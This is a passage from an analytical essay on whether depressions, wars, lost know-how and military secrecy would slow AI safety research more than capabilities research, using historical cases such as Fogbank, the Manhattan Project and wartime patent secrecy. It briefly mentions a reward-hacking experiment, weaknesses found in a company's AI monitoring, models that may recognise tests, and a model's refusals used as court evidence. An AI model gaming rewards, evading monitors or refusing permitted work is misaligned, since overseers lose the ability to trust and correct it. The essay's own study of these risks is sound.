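Bank failures during the Great Depression also reduced innovation at some large companies. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that firms with their own research operations produced fewer and less important patents if they were near failing banks. The effect was largest in industries that needed a lot of machinery and other capital. The overall damage was limited because enough of the research firms were in areas with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

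AI development needs a lot of capital, so on this evidence a developer that depends on lenders would be vulnerable. The companies in Nanda and Nicholas's study were partly protected because some American counties escaped bank failures. Today's investors are linked worldwide, so no region's lenders would be safe from an AI crash.

### Did the Depression speed technology up?

American companies hired many more researchers during the Depression. Their industrial laboratories employed about 6,300 scientists and engineers in 1927, 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940. The number grew by more than 70% between 1927 and 1933, a period that includes the worst years of the slump.

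In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, the economic historian Alexander Field proposed that the years from 1929 to 1941 saw more technological progress than any comparable span of American history. He measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. He compared 1929 with 1941 because both were years of high economic activity. Measuring to 1933 would have counted idle factories as a loss of technology.

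Field later broke the growth down by industry in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (2006). Manufacturing supplied 83% of productivity growth in the private economy outside farming between 1919 and 1929. In the Depression, its productivity grew only half as fast, and its share fell to 48%. Transport, public utilities and distribution made up the difference, helped by public spending on infrastructure such as roads. Field still defended the overall claim in a 2026 magazine article.

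He also thought researchers in the 1930s built up a stock of techniques that businesses had barely begun to use, and that this stock contributed to the growth of the 1950s and 1960s. This part of his argument resembles an algorithmic overhang.

If the same thing happened in AI, a depression would hardly delay capabilities. If developers made up all the lost time, the threshold for f in the formula would rise to 1. Safety researchers would then have to work faster than normal throughout the slump to stay ahead of where they would have been without it.

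Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer dispute Field's ranking. Their new estimates cover more industries and account better for workers' skills, and on those figures the 1930s did not have the fastest productivity growth of the century, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016). Productivity still seems to have grown rapidly through the Depression by both Field's estimates and theirs.

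Productivity is also an imperfect guide to AI because it covers the entire economy, including railways and shops, and measures the use of technology more than its discovery. A chemical company in 1935 could try a new process with a few staff and some cheap equipment, whereas the leading AI developers need ever larger training runs. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that compute accounted for much of what looked like progress in ideas. If lenders refused to finance data centres, that could slow this kind of research more than tight credit slowed most laboratories in the 1930s.

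### Years of recovery and months of AI progress

The studies define loss in different ways, but it is possible to compare how long the losses lasted.

| Shock | Groups in the comparison | Extra loss for the worse-affected group | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals from German universities, from 1933 | Departments that lost more or fewer scientists | 0.2 standard deviations of output for each 10% of scientists | Still present in 1980 |
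| Bombing of German universities | Departments with more or less damage to buildings | 0.05 standard deviations for each 10% of buildings | Gone by 1961 |
| Break-up of international science after 1914 | Scientists who relied on research from the enemy camp or from home | About 30% of yearly papers, for American biochemists | Citations still low in 1930 |
| Bombing of Japanese cities | Cities with more or less destruction | Up to half the population | About 15 years |
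| Restrictions during the 1918 influenza | Cities with longer or shorter restrictions | None | None |
| Bank failures of the 1930s | Areas with more or less severe crises | A large fall in independent patenting | Lasting |

Economic slumps also vary in length. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 100 banking crises and found that income per person took about eight years on average to return to its earlier level. American output regained its 1929 level in about 1936. Research funding need not follow the same path, as the growth of industrial laboratories shows, but small organisations that depend on spare wealth might have to wait that long for their funding to recover.

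Economists call the bombing of German universities a temporary shock because its effects disappeared in under 20 years. AI progress is much faster than that recovery. If dangerous AI is four years of normal work away, a 15-year setback may last for all the time safety researchers have left. For them, a department that recovers by 1961 would differ little in practice from one still behind in 1980.

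The same applies to capabilities research. If a war destroyed chip plants and they took 15 years to replace, as the most pessimistic estimate for Taiwan assumes, the slowdown would last much longer than the four years of normal work in this example. AI would arrive late, and safety researchers might have time to rebuild even a badly damaged field. The outcome would then depend on whether safety or capabilities research recovered first, and the historical evidence is mixed. In Germany, people took longer to replace than buildings, but the equipment that AI needs is far harder to replace than a university building.

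A small loss also matters more in a fast-growing field. Between 1918 and 1926, a German physicist who missed a year of foreign journals could still catch up on most of the important work. A safety researcher who lost access to new models for a year might find that companies had replaced the systems he had been studying. Some of his results would apply to the new ones, but nobody can say how many.

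### No precedent for nuclear war

Hiroshima is the nearest studied case to a nuclear attack on an AI centre. According to Hsu's discussion of *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024), the bomb destroyed nearly all buildings within two kilometres, and the city's population fell from around 350,000 to 136,518. The paper compared city blocks before and after the attack and found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years. Davis and Weinstein estimate that the city as a whole took until about 1975 to return to its pre-war growth path.

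Takeda and Yamagishi attribute the centre's recovery largely to the benefits of being near other people and businesses, and to the expectation that others would come back. They could not explain it by the location's natural advantages. In their model, the centre could have stayed empty if people had expected it to. A scattered research field may depend similarly on expectations, since few people would return to alignment work without some confidence that colleagues and funders would return too.

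Hiroshima recovered with help from places that no atomic bomb had struck. Its outskirts were less damaged and gained people immediately after the attack, the rest of Japan could send food and building materials, and the world economy was about to grow quickly. None of these studies covers a case on the scale of a nuclear war between large powers, which could destroy dozens of cities, cut power across continents and reduce harvests in countries that took no part. Using the Japanese recovery times to predict recovery from such a war would be guesswork, because the Japanese cities depended on outside help that might not be available.

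## Case studies of lost know-how

People rebuilding after a disaster rely partly on documents and partly on what survivors still know how to do. Some who expect an involuntary pause to harm alignment think this favours capabilities research. Companies keep their training code, chip designs and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) in files that other engineers could use later. On this view, safety research depends on the judgement of a few small teams and would mostly disappear with them.

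The history of nuclear weapons offers a way to check how much skill documents leave out. Several countries tried to copy a bomb from written descriptions, and the United States forgot how to make a component of its own warheads.

### What bomb designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared their accounts with the history of bomb programmes around the world (study reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*).

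The first designers of the atomic bomb expected an easy job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff. The basic idea of the bomb was ready by early 1943, and much of the remaining work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

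By the late 1980s designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. They still counted a prediction as pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured result, and they used judgement to decide which parts of the simulation to trust. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a secret textbook and found he couldn't. Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, and even a recruit with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful. Interviewees thought the country had 50 to 70 good designers.

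People who had only documents struggled. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and spy, gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. They took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. The British copy took five years and ended up with a different design. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master the difficult part.

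MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to this evidence. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had, which suggests that documents, or just knowing it was possible, can sometimes be enough.

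An American experiment in the 1960s also supports the case for written knowledge. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they never had to build it, and the countries that copied bombs had lost most of their time in building them.

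Forgetting also takes a long time. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that knowledge of bomb design might vanish after about two generations without new designs. A two-year shock would be far too short for that, so it would destroy AI skills only if it killed the people who had them or drove them permanently into other work.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The government closed the plant that made it, at least partly because the material is extremely hazardous, according to Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. In 2000 it decided to resume making Fogbank to refurbish the warheads. By then it had lost nearly all its knowledge of the process, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs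 forgot how to make parts* quotes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that blamed poor records and the departure of almost every expert.

At first, the new material did not match the old. Scientists eventually traced the problem to modern purification, which removed an impurity present in one of the original ingredients. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even careful records would have left it out.

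By 2009 the agency responsible was making Fogbank again. It claimed, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that the new product was at least as good as the original. The anti-nuclear group Nuclear Watch New Mexico complained in *Curating the Stockpile* that people had used the loss to argue for entirely new warheads, when the agency only needed to give production some priority.

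Both accounts suggest that an organisation can recover a lost skill if it has money, time and a strong reason to try. The American government had all three, and recovery still took most of a decade. The government now works hard to avoid losing such skills again, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and passes on weapons knowledge. An AI safety group with ten staff and a two-year grant has nobody to do that work.

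Alignment research may lose know-how for the same reason the Fogbank plant closed, because some valuable safety experiments are hazardous. In one, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks it could pass by cheating. In a crisis, a nervous government or a company short of security staff might stop this work early, and the people who knew how to do it safely would move on to other work.

### When a leading scientist dies

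The safety field is small enough that losing a few prominent people could matter. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. It compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and after about five years their extra papers made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These newcomers drew on newer ideas and published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%.

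Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Very few of the dead scientists had sat on funding panels or edited journals, so they had probably not been keeping rivals out directly. The growth seemed weaker in tight-knit subfields and where the dead scientist's collaborators held influential positions, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

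An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010), measured collaborators' work as a whole after 112 sudden deaths. Their quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. That is much less than 20.7%, so many of them probably shifted some of their effort to other subjects. A safety researcher whose mentor died might do the same and leave the field.

These results are more hopeful than the record of German departments that lost scientists in the 1930s and were still behind in 1980. But the outcome depends heavily on how many people in a field are collaborators of its leading figures. If they write a share s of its papers, and the two effects stay the same size, total output changes by

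−0.207s + 0.086(1 − s)

In the life-science subfields, collaborators wrote about 11% of the papers, so output rises by about 5%. That matches Azoulay and colleagues' estimate of the overall effect, which was too imprecise to rule out no change. The gain would disappear if collaborators wrote 29% of the papers. If they wrote 60%, which is easy to imagine in a field where a few organisations employ many of the researchers, output would fall by 9%.

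A disaster that did this to the whole safety field would reduce lasting safety capacity (r) to 0.91. In the best case in the earlier table, safety researchers gained three months of work from a 24-month shock. With r at 0.91, they would lose about half a month instead.

The real loss could be larger, because the life scientists who moved into vacant subfields still had their salaries and laboratories. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. Many thousands of machine-learning researchers could in principle move into safety work, but a disaster would disrupt their lives too. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure.

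On the other hand, AI safety might also have famous figures whose views discourage newcomers. If their favourite approaches are wrong, the field could do better without their influence, even if it produced less research. Counting papers can't settle this, because nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will work.

### What AI researchers have written down

The written record in AI includes material that anyone can download and material that only one company holds. This difference may matter as much as the one between capabilities and safety.

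| Form of knowledge | Capabilities research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Public files | Papers, open-source training code, weights of downloadable models | Papers on methods, open-source tools, many evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) |
| Private files | Weights and training recipes of the strongest models, chip designs, settings for chipmaking equipment | Reports of internal incidents, flawed training tasks, details of weaknesses in safeguards |
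| Skill that people carry | Running very large training jobs, making advanced chips, guessing which small experiments will work at scale | Guessing how a model will fail, spotting misleading test results, designing tests that a model does not recognise as tests |

Losing a few safety teams would not erase the methods they had published, because people in many countries have copies that would survive almost anything short of a global collapse. Safety researchers publish much of their work because they want every developer to use it, while companies keep their best training methods secret. The method of training models on human preferences, for example, is now in many papers and free software packages, so it would survive the loss of everyone who invented it.

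Safety knowledge could more plausibly be lost while capabilities survive if it is kept in private files. If an AI company went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the weights of its models for a lot of money. Its incident reports would have few buyers and might expose the new owner to lawsuits. An engineer rebuilding the company's systems could end up with the models and no record of the times they misbehaved. Outside groups such as METR and Redwood may know some of this history, but they usually agree to keep parts of it confidential.

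Even complete files can leave out something essential, as the Fogbank files left out the impurity. A published evaluation may give reliable results only because its designers habitually read the model's answers and discard odd ones, and they might never think to mention this.

### Where capabilities skill is more fragile

The strongest evidence against the claimed asymmetry comes from chipmaking. Few skills depend so heavily on experience, which is one reason replacing Taiwan's chip industry could take years. Money can't quickly replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and some relevant software from Western companies for its bomb programme, but still had not built a bomb by 1991. Its biggest weakness was a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor.

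Capabilities research would therefore lose more know-how from a war that killed or scattered chip engineers than alignment would from any plausible loss of safety researchers.

The know-how for running large training jobs seems less fragile, because engineers have built much of it into software. When Meta trained its OPT model in 2021 and 2022 on about 1,000 chips, hardware failures forced its staff to restart the job by hand at least 35 times in two months. During 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,000 chips, which Meta reported in 2024, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, but staff had to intervene substantially only three times. Meta also published the OPT team's logbook, which a new team could learn from.

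AI companies have also caught up with each other's models within months, whereas countries that copied the atomic bomb took years. This is partly because AI researchers change employers and take their skills with them. War or closed borders could stop researchers from moving between countries, but their skills would probably keep spreading within a country as long as several companies there survived.

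### Where safety skill is more fragile

Safety researchers may have less tacit skill to lose than chip engineers, but would find the loss harder to notice. An engineer who no longer knows how to train a large model finds out quickly, because the training fails or the model scores badly. A safety team with poor judgement could approve a dangerous model and discover the mistake only after people had started using it.

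Something similar happened to bomb designers. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years, and some senior staff left the laboratories towards the end of the pause. Those who remained came to rely more on computer simulations. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." After testing resumed, an experiment showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

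AI developers who restarted after a long pause might trust old evaluations in the same way. The tests would still run and give scores, but the people who remembered why a good score could be misleading might be gone. Bomb designers could check their beliefs by setting off a bomb, but there is no equally clear test of whether a very capable model would behave well in a situation it has never encountered.

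Knowing that a task is possible also makes it easier to relearn. Soviet scientists pursued fewer approaches than the Americans because they already knew that a plutonium bomb worked. Survivors of a disaster would know that training a Transformer on enough text with enough compute produces a capable model. That one-sentence fact may be the most valuable in capabilities research. Survivors would also know a few safety methods that work reasonably well on today's models, but not which method, if any, works on systems much more capable than people, because nobody knows that now.

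### How many people hold these skills

There seems to be no published count of how many people have each kind of safety skill. McAleese's count for 2025 consists of about 600 technical researchers and about 500 people who work on policy, field-building and related subjects. The technical researchers have several specialities, so the number who can, for example, examine a frontier model for signs of deliberate deception must be far smaller. It could be close to the 50 to 70 bomb designers the United States had in the late 1980s.

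But bomb designers had usually trained for many years, and most safety researchers haven't had time to. By McAleese's counts, at least 64% of the people in the field in 2025 had joined within about three years. If people can learn useful safety skills quickly, a disaster would do limited lasting damage. Otherwise, at most the 400 or so people who joined earlier have real expertise, and the field is more fragile than its size suggests.

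Some alignment skills may be easier to replace than others. A good engineer can probably learn to run standard evaluations in a few months. MATS, a training programme in AI safety, initially places newcomers with experienced mentors for around three months, much like the apprenticeships at the weapons laboratories. This works only while there are enough mentors. If a disaster removed half of them, the field could still fill its vacancies but would have fewer people able to correct beginners' mistakes.

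Only a few outside groups have closely examined AI companies' safeguards. Losing two or three of them could end most independent checking, even if nearly everyone in the field survived.

Advanced chipmaking depends even more on a single company, TSMC, but TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. A pandemic that killed 5% of its staff would leave tens of thousands who could train replacements.

### Skill that a company can copy

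MacKenzie and Spinardi assume that tacit skill passes from person to person and is lost if nobody learns it. AI systems weaken that assumption. Nobody can write down a model's skills by reading its weights, just as nobody could write down the bomb designer's judgement, but a company can copy the weights exactly. If a model that could do research survived, along with enough chips and electricity, a laboratory that had lost most of its staff could keep working by running many copies of it.

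An AI model would help whichever kind of research it was good at. Developers can train a model on capabilities tasks with a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs faster or a smaller model scores higher. Good judgement about safety is harder to score, so AI systems will probably learn it more slowly. A model would also pick up published safety methods during ordinary training, but it would know about a company's private incidents only if the company gave it the reports.

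People would also have to decide whether to trust the model's judgement about safety, since it might have the faults they wanted it to look for. Experienced researchers could check some of its work, but if a disaster had killed or dispersed them, the survivors would depend more on the model and be less able to tell whether it was right.

The benefit also depends on who owns the surviving weights. A company or government that held them would decide how many copies to put on safety work. Independent groups would have to use downloadable models, which have usually been weaker than the companies' best. They could prepare by saving copies of the strongest ones, but they might not be able to afford to run them during a chip shortage.

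## Case studies of wartime secrecy and military sponsorship

A government that had the best surviving models after a disaster could decide who used them and for what. Some people who expect an involuntary pause to harm alignment think a government at war would restart capabilities research before anyone else could, fund it from the defence budget and classify the results. The United States did much the same with physics and electronics in the 1940s.

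### How the American government directed research

In June 1940, as France fell, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to let civilian scientists organise research for the military. From 1941 they worked through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush ran. OSRD signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies, worth about half a billion dollars, and built few laboratories of its own. It funded the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which started in the autumn of 1940 and had nearly 4,000 people working on radar by the end of the war.

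Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, shows that American patent filings had fallen by nearly half by 1943, as companies moved people and materials into war production. So the war sped up the research that the government wanted and slowed much of the rest.

The government also decided who got scarce materials. Within days of taking over the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb in September 1942, the army engineer Leslie Groves obtained authority to give its orders the highest priority rating whenever they needed it. Copper was short, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind its electromagnets. A wartime AI project with similar backing would get chips and electricity before university groups and non-profits.

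Fields that receive wartime funding can keep their advantage after the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that OSRD's spending led to clusters of high-technology companies and jobs around the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted permanently toward the subjects that OSRD had funded. If armed forces paid for capabilities research and ignored alignment for three or four years, students and companies might keep favoring capabilities long afterwards.

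Besides weapons, OSRD funded work on penicillin and malaria because soldiers were dying of infections. Alignment research could likewise do well in a military programme if officials believed they couldn't win without it. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, warn against generalising too freely from that war. One difference is that OSRD recruited scientists from universities with little money, whereas today's leading AI researchers work for some of the richest companies in the world.

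### Keeping fission secret

Physicists began to censor themselves before any government told them to. Early in 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission, because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements anyway. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journals to send fission papers to a committee, which could hold them back until after the war.

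Secrecy about graphite may have slowed the German nuclear project. Enrico Fermi's team in New York found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and at Leo Szilard's urging the team kept the result secret. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered.

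Secrecy could also reveal the work it was meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

AI companies already keep their best training methods secret, so military secrecy would change capabilities research less than it changed physics in 1940. It would affect safety researchers more, since they are used to publishing.

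### Patents under seal

The best data on the harm secrecy does come from patents. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep an application secret for as long as its disclosure might harm the country's defence. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years.

Officials from four agencies reviewed patent applications, and one recommendation was enough to seal an invention. All four had to agree to release it, which took two to six months. A reviewer at the time admitted that the natural tendency was to play safe. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications. Between 1942 and 1944, it sealed between a quarter and a third of applications in computing and communications, which included radar. It lifted nearly all the orders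 in November 1945 but kept the atomic ones.

Gross used that sudden release to measure how secrecy affected later invention. Inventions filed in 1940 had stayed secret for years and those filed in 1945 for only months, so he compared later inventors' use of the two groups, relative to similar inventions that were never secret. Among firms and inventors without OSRD contracts, a once-secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than one from 1940. The gap appeared in citations from inventions filed three or four years afterwards, then faded. Because researchers did eventually build on the ideas, Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on invention.

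Gross found no such loss for inventions by OSRD's contractors. This may be because contractors could get permission to share a sealed invention with military suppliers. Other inventors could ask for permission too, but those without a government customer may have had less use for it. Firms that received many secrecy orders were also less likely to keep patenting in the affected fields, even as late as 1960. Small firms and those without contracts accounted for most of this effect. Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing. Gross thinks many of them cut back on research, since relying on trade secrets would have been easier for large firms than for small ones.

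For AI, this is probably the most worrying result in the historical record. A few favoured developers would resemble OSRD's contractors, who lost little, and independent safety groups would resemble the small firms outside it. If dangerous AI were only four years of work away, a three-year delay would also matter far more to those groups than it did to a chemical company in 1945.

### Safety staff and critics inside a secret project

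Groves wanted everyone on the Manhattan Project to know only what they needed for their own job. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly talks open to all the scientists, because he thought they couldn't solve the problems otherwise. Most other sites followed Groves's rule.

Richard Feynman later recounted that secrecy nearly caused a disaster at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The staff were storing large quantities of enriched uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction, and the army didn't want to tell them what the material was for. Los Alamos sent Feynman to say that it could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the danger arose. The officer in charge agreed within minutes, and engineers redesigned the plant. Feynman told this as a funny story three decades later, so some details may be embellished,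 but it shows how a rule meant to protect a project can keep a warning from the people who need it.

The project did pay for safety work. From 1942, a health division based in Chicago set limits on workers' radiation exposure and designed shielding and instruments. Managers needed this work because they could not build a bomb with sick staff. Los Alamos physicists also calculated in secret whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

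But outsiders could not check how the safety staff behaved. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it, usually without telling them. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, ordered staff to keep such experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

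In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck unsuccessfully proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries before using it on a city. The next month Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Both documents were secret, so the scientists could not appeal to Congress or the press.

### The Pentagon as a customer

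In peacetime, the American military has been a small customer of the AI industry. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts in July 2025 to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. Their combined maximum is about 0.4% of what the four largest technology companies spent on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026.

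The Pentagon mostly adapts models already built with private money, and it often lags behind the public in using them. One American official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home produced what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon does not look ready to lead capabilities research.

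A crash could change that within months. The armed forces could not easily replace private investment, because the four companies were spending at a yearly rate not far below the American defence budget of about $1 trillion. But the data centres would still exist after a crash, and renting 100,000 AI chips at a hypothetical $2 an hour each would cost about $1.75 billion a year, less than 0.2% of that budget. Laid-off engineers would need work, and a government at war would have a reason to hire them. The claim that capabilities research would restart first under military sponsorship is therefore most plausible when a war and a crash coincide.

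In the best case from the earlier table, safety researchers gained three months of work from a 24-month shock because capabilities research ran at a quarter of its normal speed. If the military revived capabilities research to three quarters of normal speed for the second year, developers would complete 12 months of capabilities work during the shock instead of six, and the three-month gain would become a three-month loss.

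### The dispute over limits on use

By the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was using its position as a customer to set terms. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of military contracts. In May, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that the department had agreements with eight other companies to run their AI on classified networks. By September, according to Vincent, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models.

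Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear it.

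Both of Anthropic's limits concerned what people do with AI, not whether an AI system stays under human control. But the appeals court also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though Anthropic can't alter the model once the military has it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Part of the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes. Alignment researchers train models to refuse some requests, and the ruling gives developers a commercial reason to do less of this for military customers.

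War also made the judges more deferential. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing one company's financial losses against the military's need for AI "during an active military conflict". In a war larger than the one with Iran, a developer that wanted to restart cautiously could expect even less help from the courts.

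This power also has limits. Anthropic says that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion in its share sale in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could afford to refuse because it had other customers and willing investors, which it might not have after a crash.

Other companies also seem to have won conditions. One contract requires human oversight when AI systems act with some autonomy, according to an unnamed source in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). OpenAI says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes decisions automatically. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* doubt that such promises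 mean much unless the contracts spell them out.

### A government-run project and the powers to create one

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. No such programme is known to have started in the United States. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in favour of concentrating the programme on curing cancer, reports that several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to it.

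Politicians and commentators proposed greater government control of AI throughout 2026, for very different reasons:

- President Trump suggested in June that the government might take a stake in AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.
- Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few rich men.
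- Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes a bill for a federal AI department that would halt frontier development until it had written safety rules. It has little chance of passing.

Opponents include Adam Thierer, who rejected political control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gibbons, who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

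In an emergency, a president could act on AI before this argument is settled, because American law already gives the government several powers it could use.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president can make companies fill defence orders first and can allocate scarce goods and services, probably including chips and cloud computing | Congress has to renew it periodically |
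| Executive order on classified information | Officials can classify information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce | It doesn't cover research that a company does entirely on its own |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | The Patent Office can seal private applications, one year at a time | It covers only inventions that somebody tries to patent |
| Export controls | Officials can restrict sharing technology with foreigners, including those working in America | They mostly exempt published research |

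The first power is the strongest for directing compute. Amodei said in February 2026 that officials had threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits. Classification is narrower, but a contract is enough to subject a company's work to it. If most developers depended on military funding after a crash, the government could classify much of frontier AI research without any new law.

In a war, officials can quickly expand their use of powers they otherwise rarely use. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications. Its wartime rate was 200 times as high.

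### How classification would cut off outside researchers

If a frontier project became classified, outside researchers would lose access to both the findings and the models, which would run on computers that only people with a security clearance may use. In October 2026, newspapers could report that METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but in a classified project the same report might go only to a few officials.

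Outside researchers would need a clearance to join the project. A clearance can take many months and normally goes only to American citizens, which would exclude a good part of the field. Those who joined might have to submit everything they later wrote on the subject for official review. Colleagues outside could not repeat their experiments or tell whether a published finding of safety was based on good tests.

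Governments can make exceptions to these rules for people they want badly enough. Fermi was still an Italian citizen, and Italy was at war with the United States, when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Britain's AI Security Institute might also keep some access because it is part of an allied government. But officials would decide whom to admit, and they might exclude critics.

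Something like this has already begun with military uses of AI. Biddle obtained the 2025 contracts only by suing the government, which had blacked out much of the text. The Los Angeles Times reported that hundreds of Google employees asked the company in the spring to refuse classified work, partly because such work could allow harmful uses without their knowledge.

Secrecy's effect on alignment depends on whether it slows safety or capabilities research more. In the scenario with a military restart, safety research lost three months. Developers completed 12 of their 48 months of work during the shock and regained three through catch-up, which left 33. If secrecy kept the safety field at 90% of its former strength over those 33 months, the field would lose another 3.3 months, for a total of 6.3. But if secrecy also slowed capabilities research after the shock by 10%, dangerous AI would arrive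 later and the extra loss would vanish.

### Where military control might help

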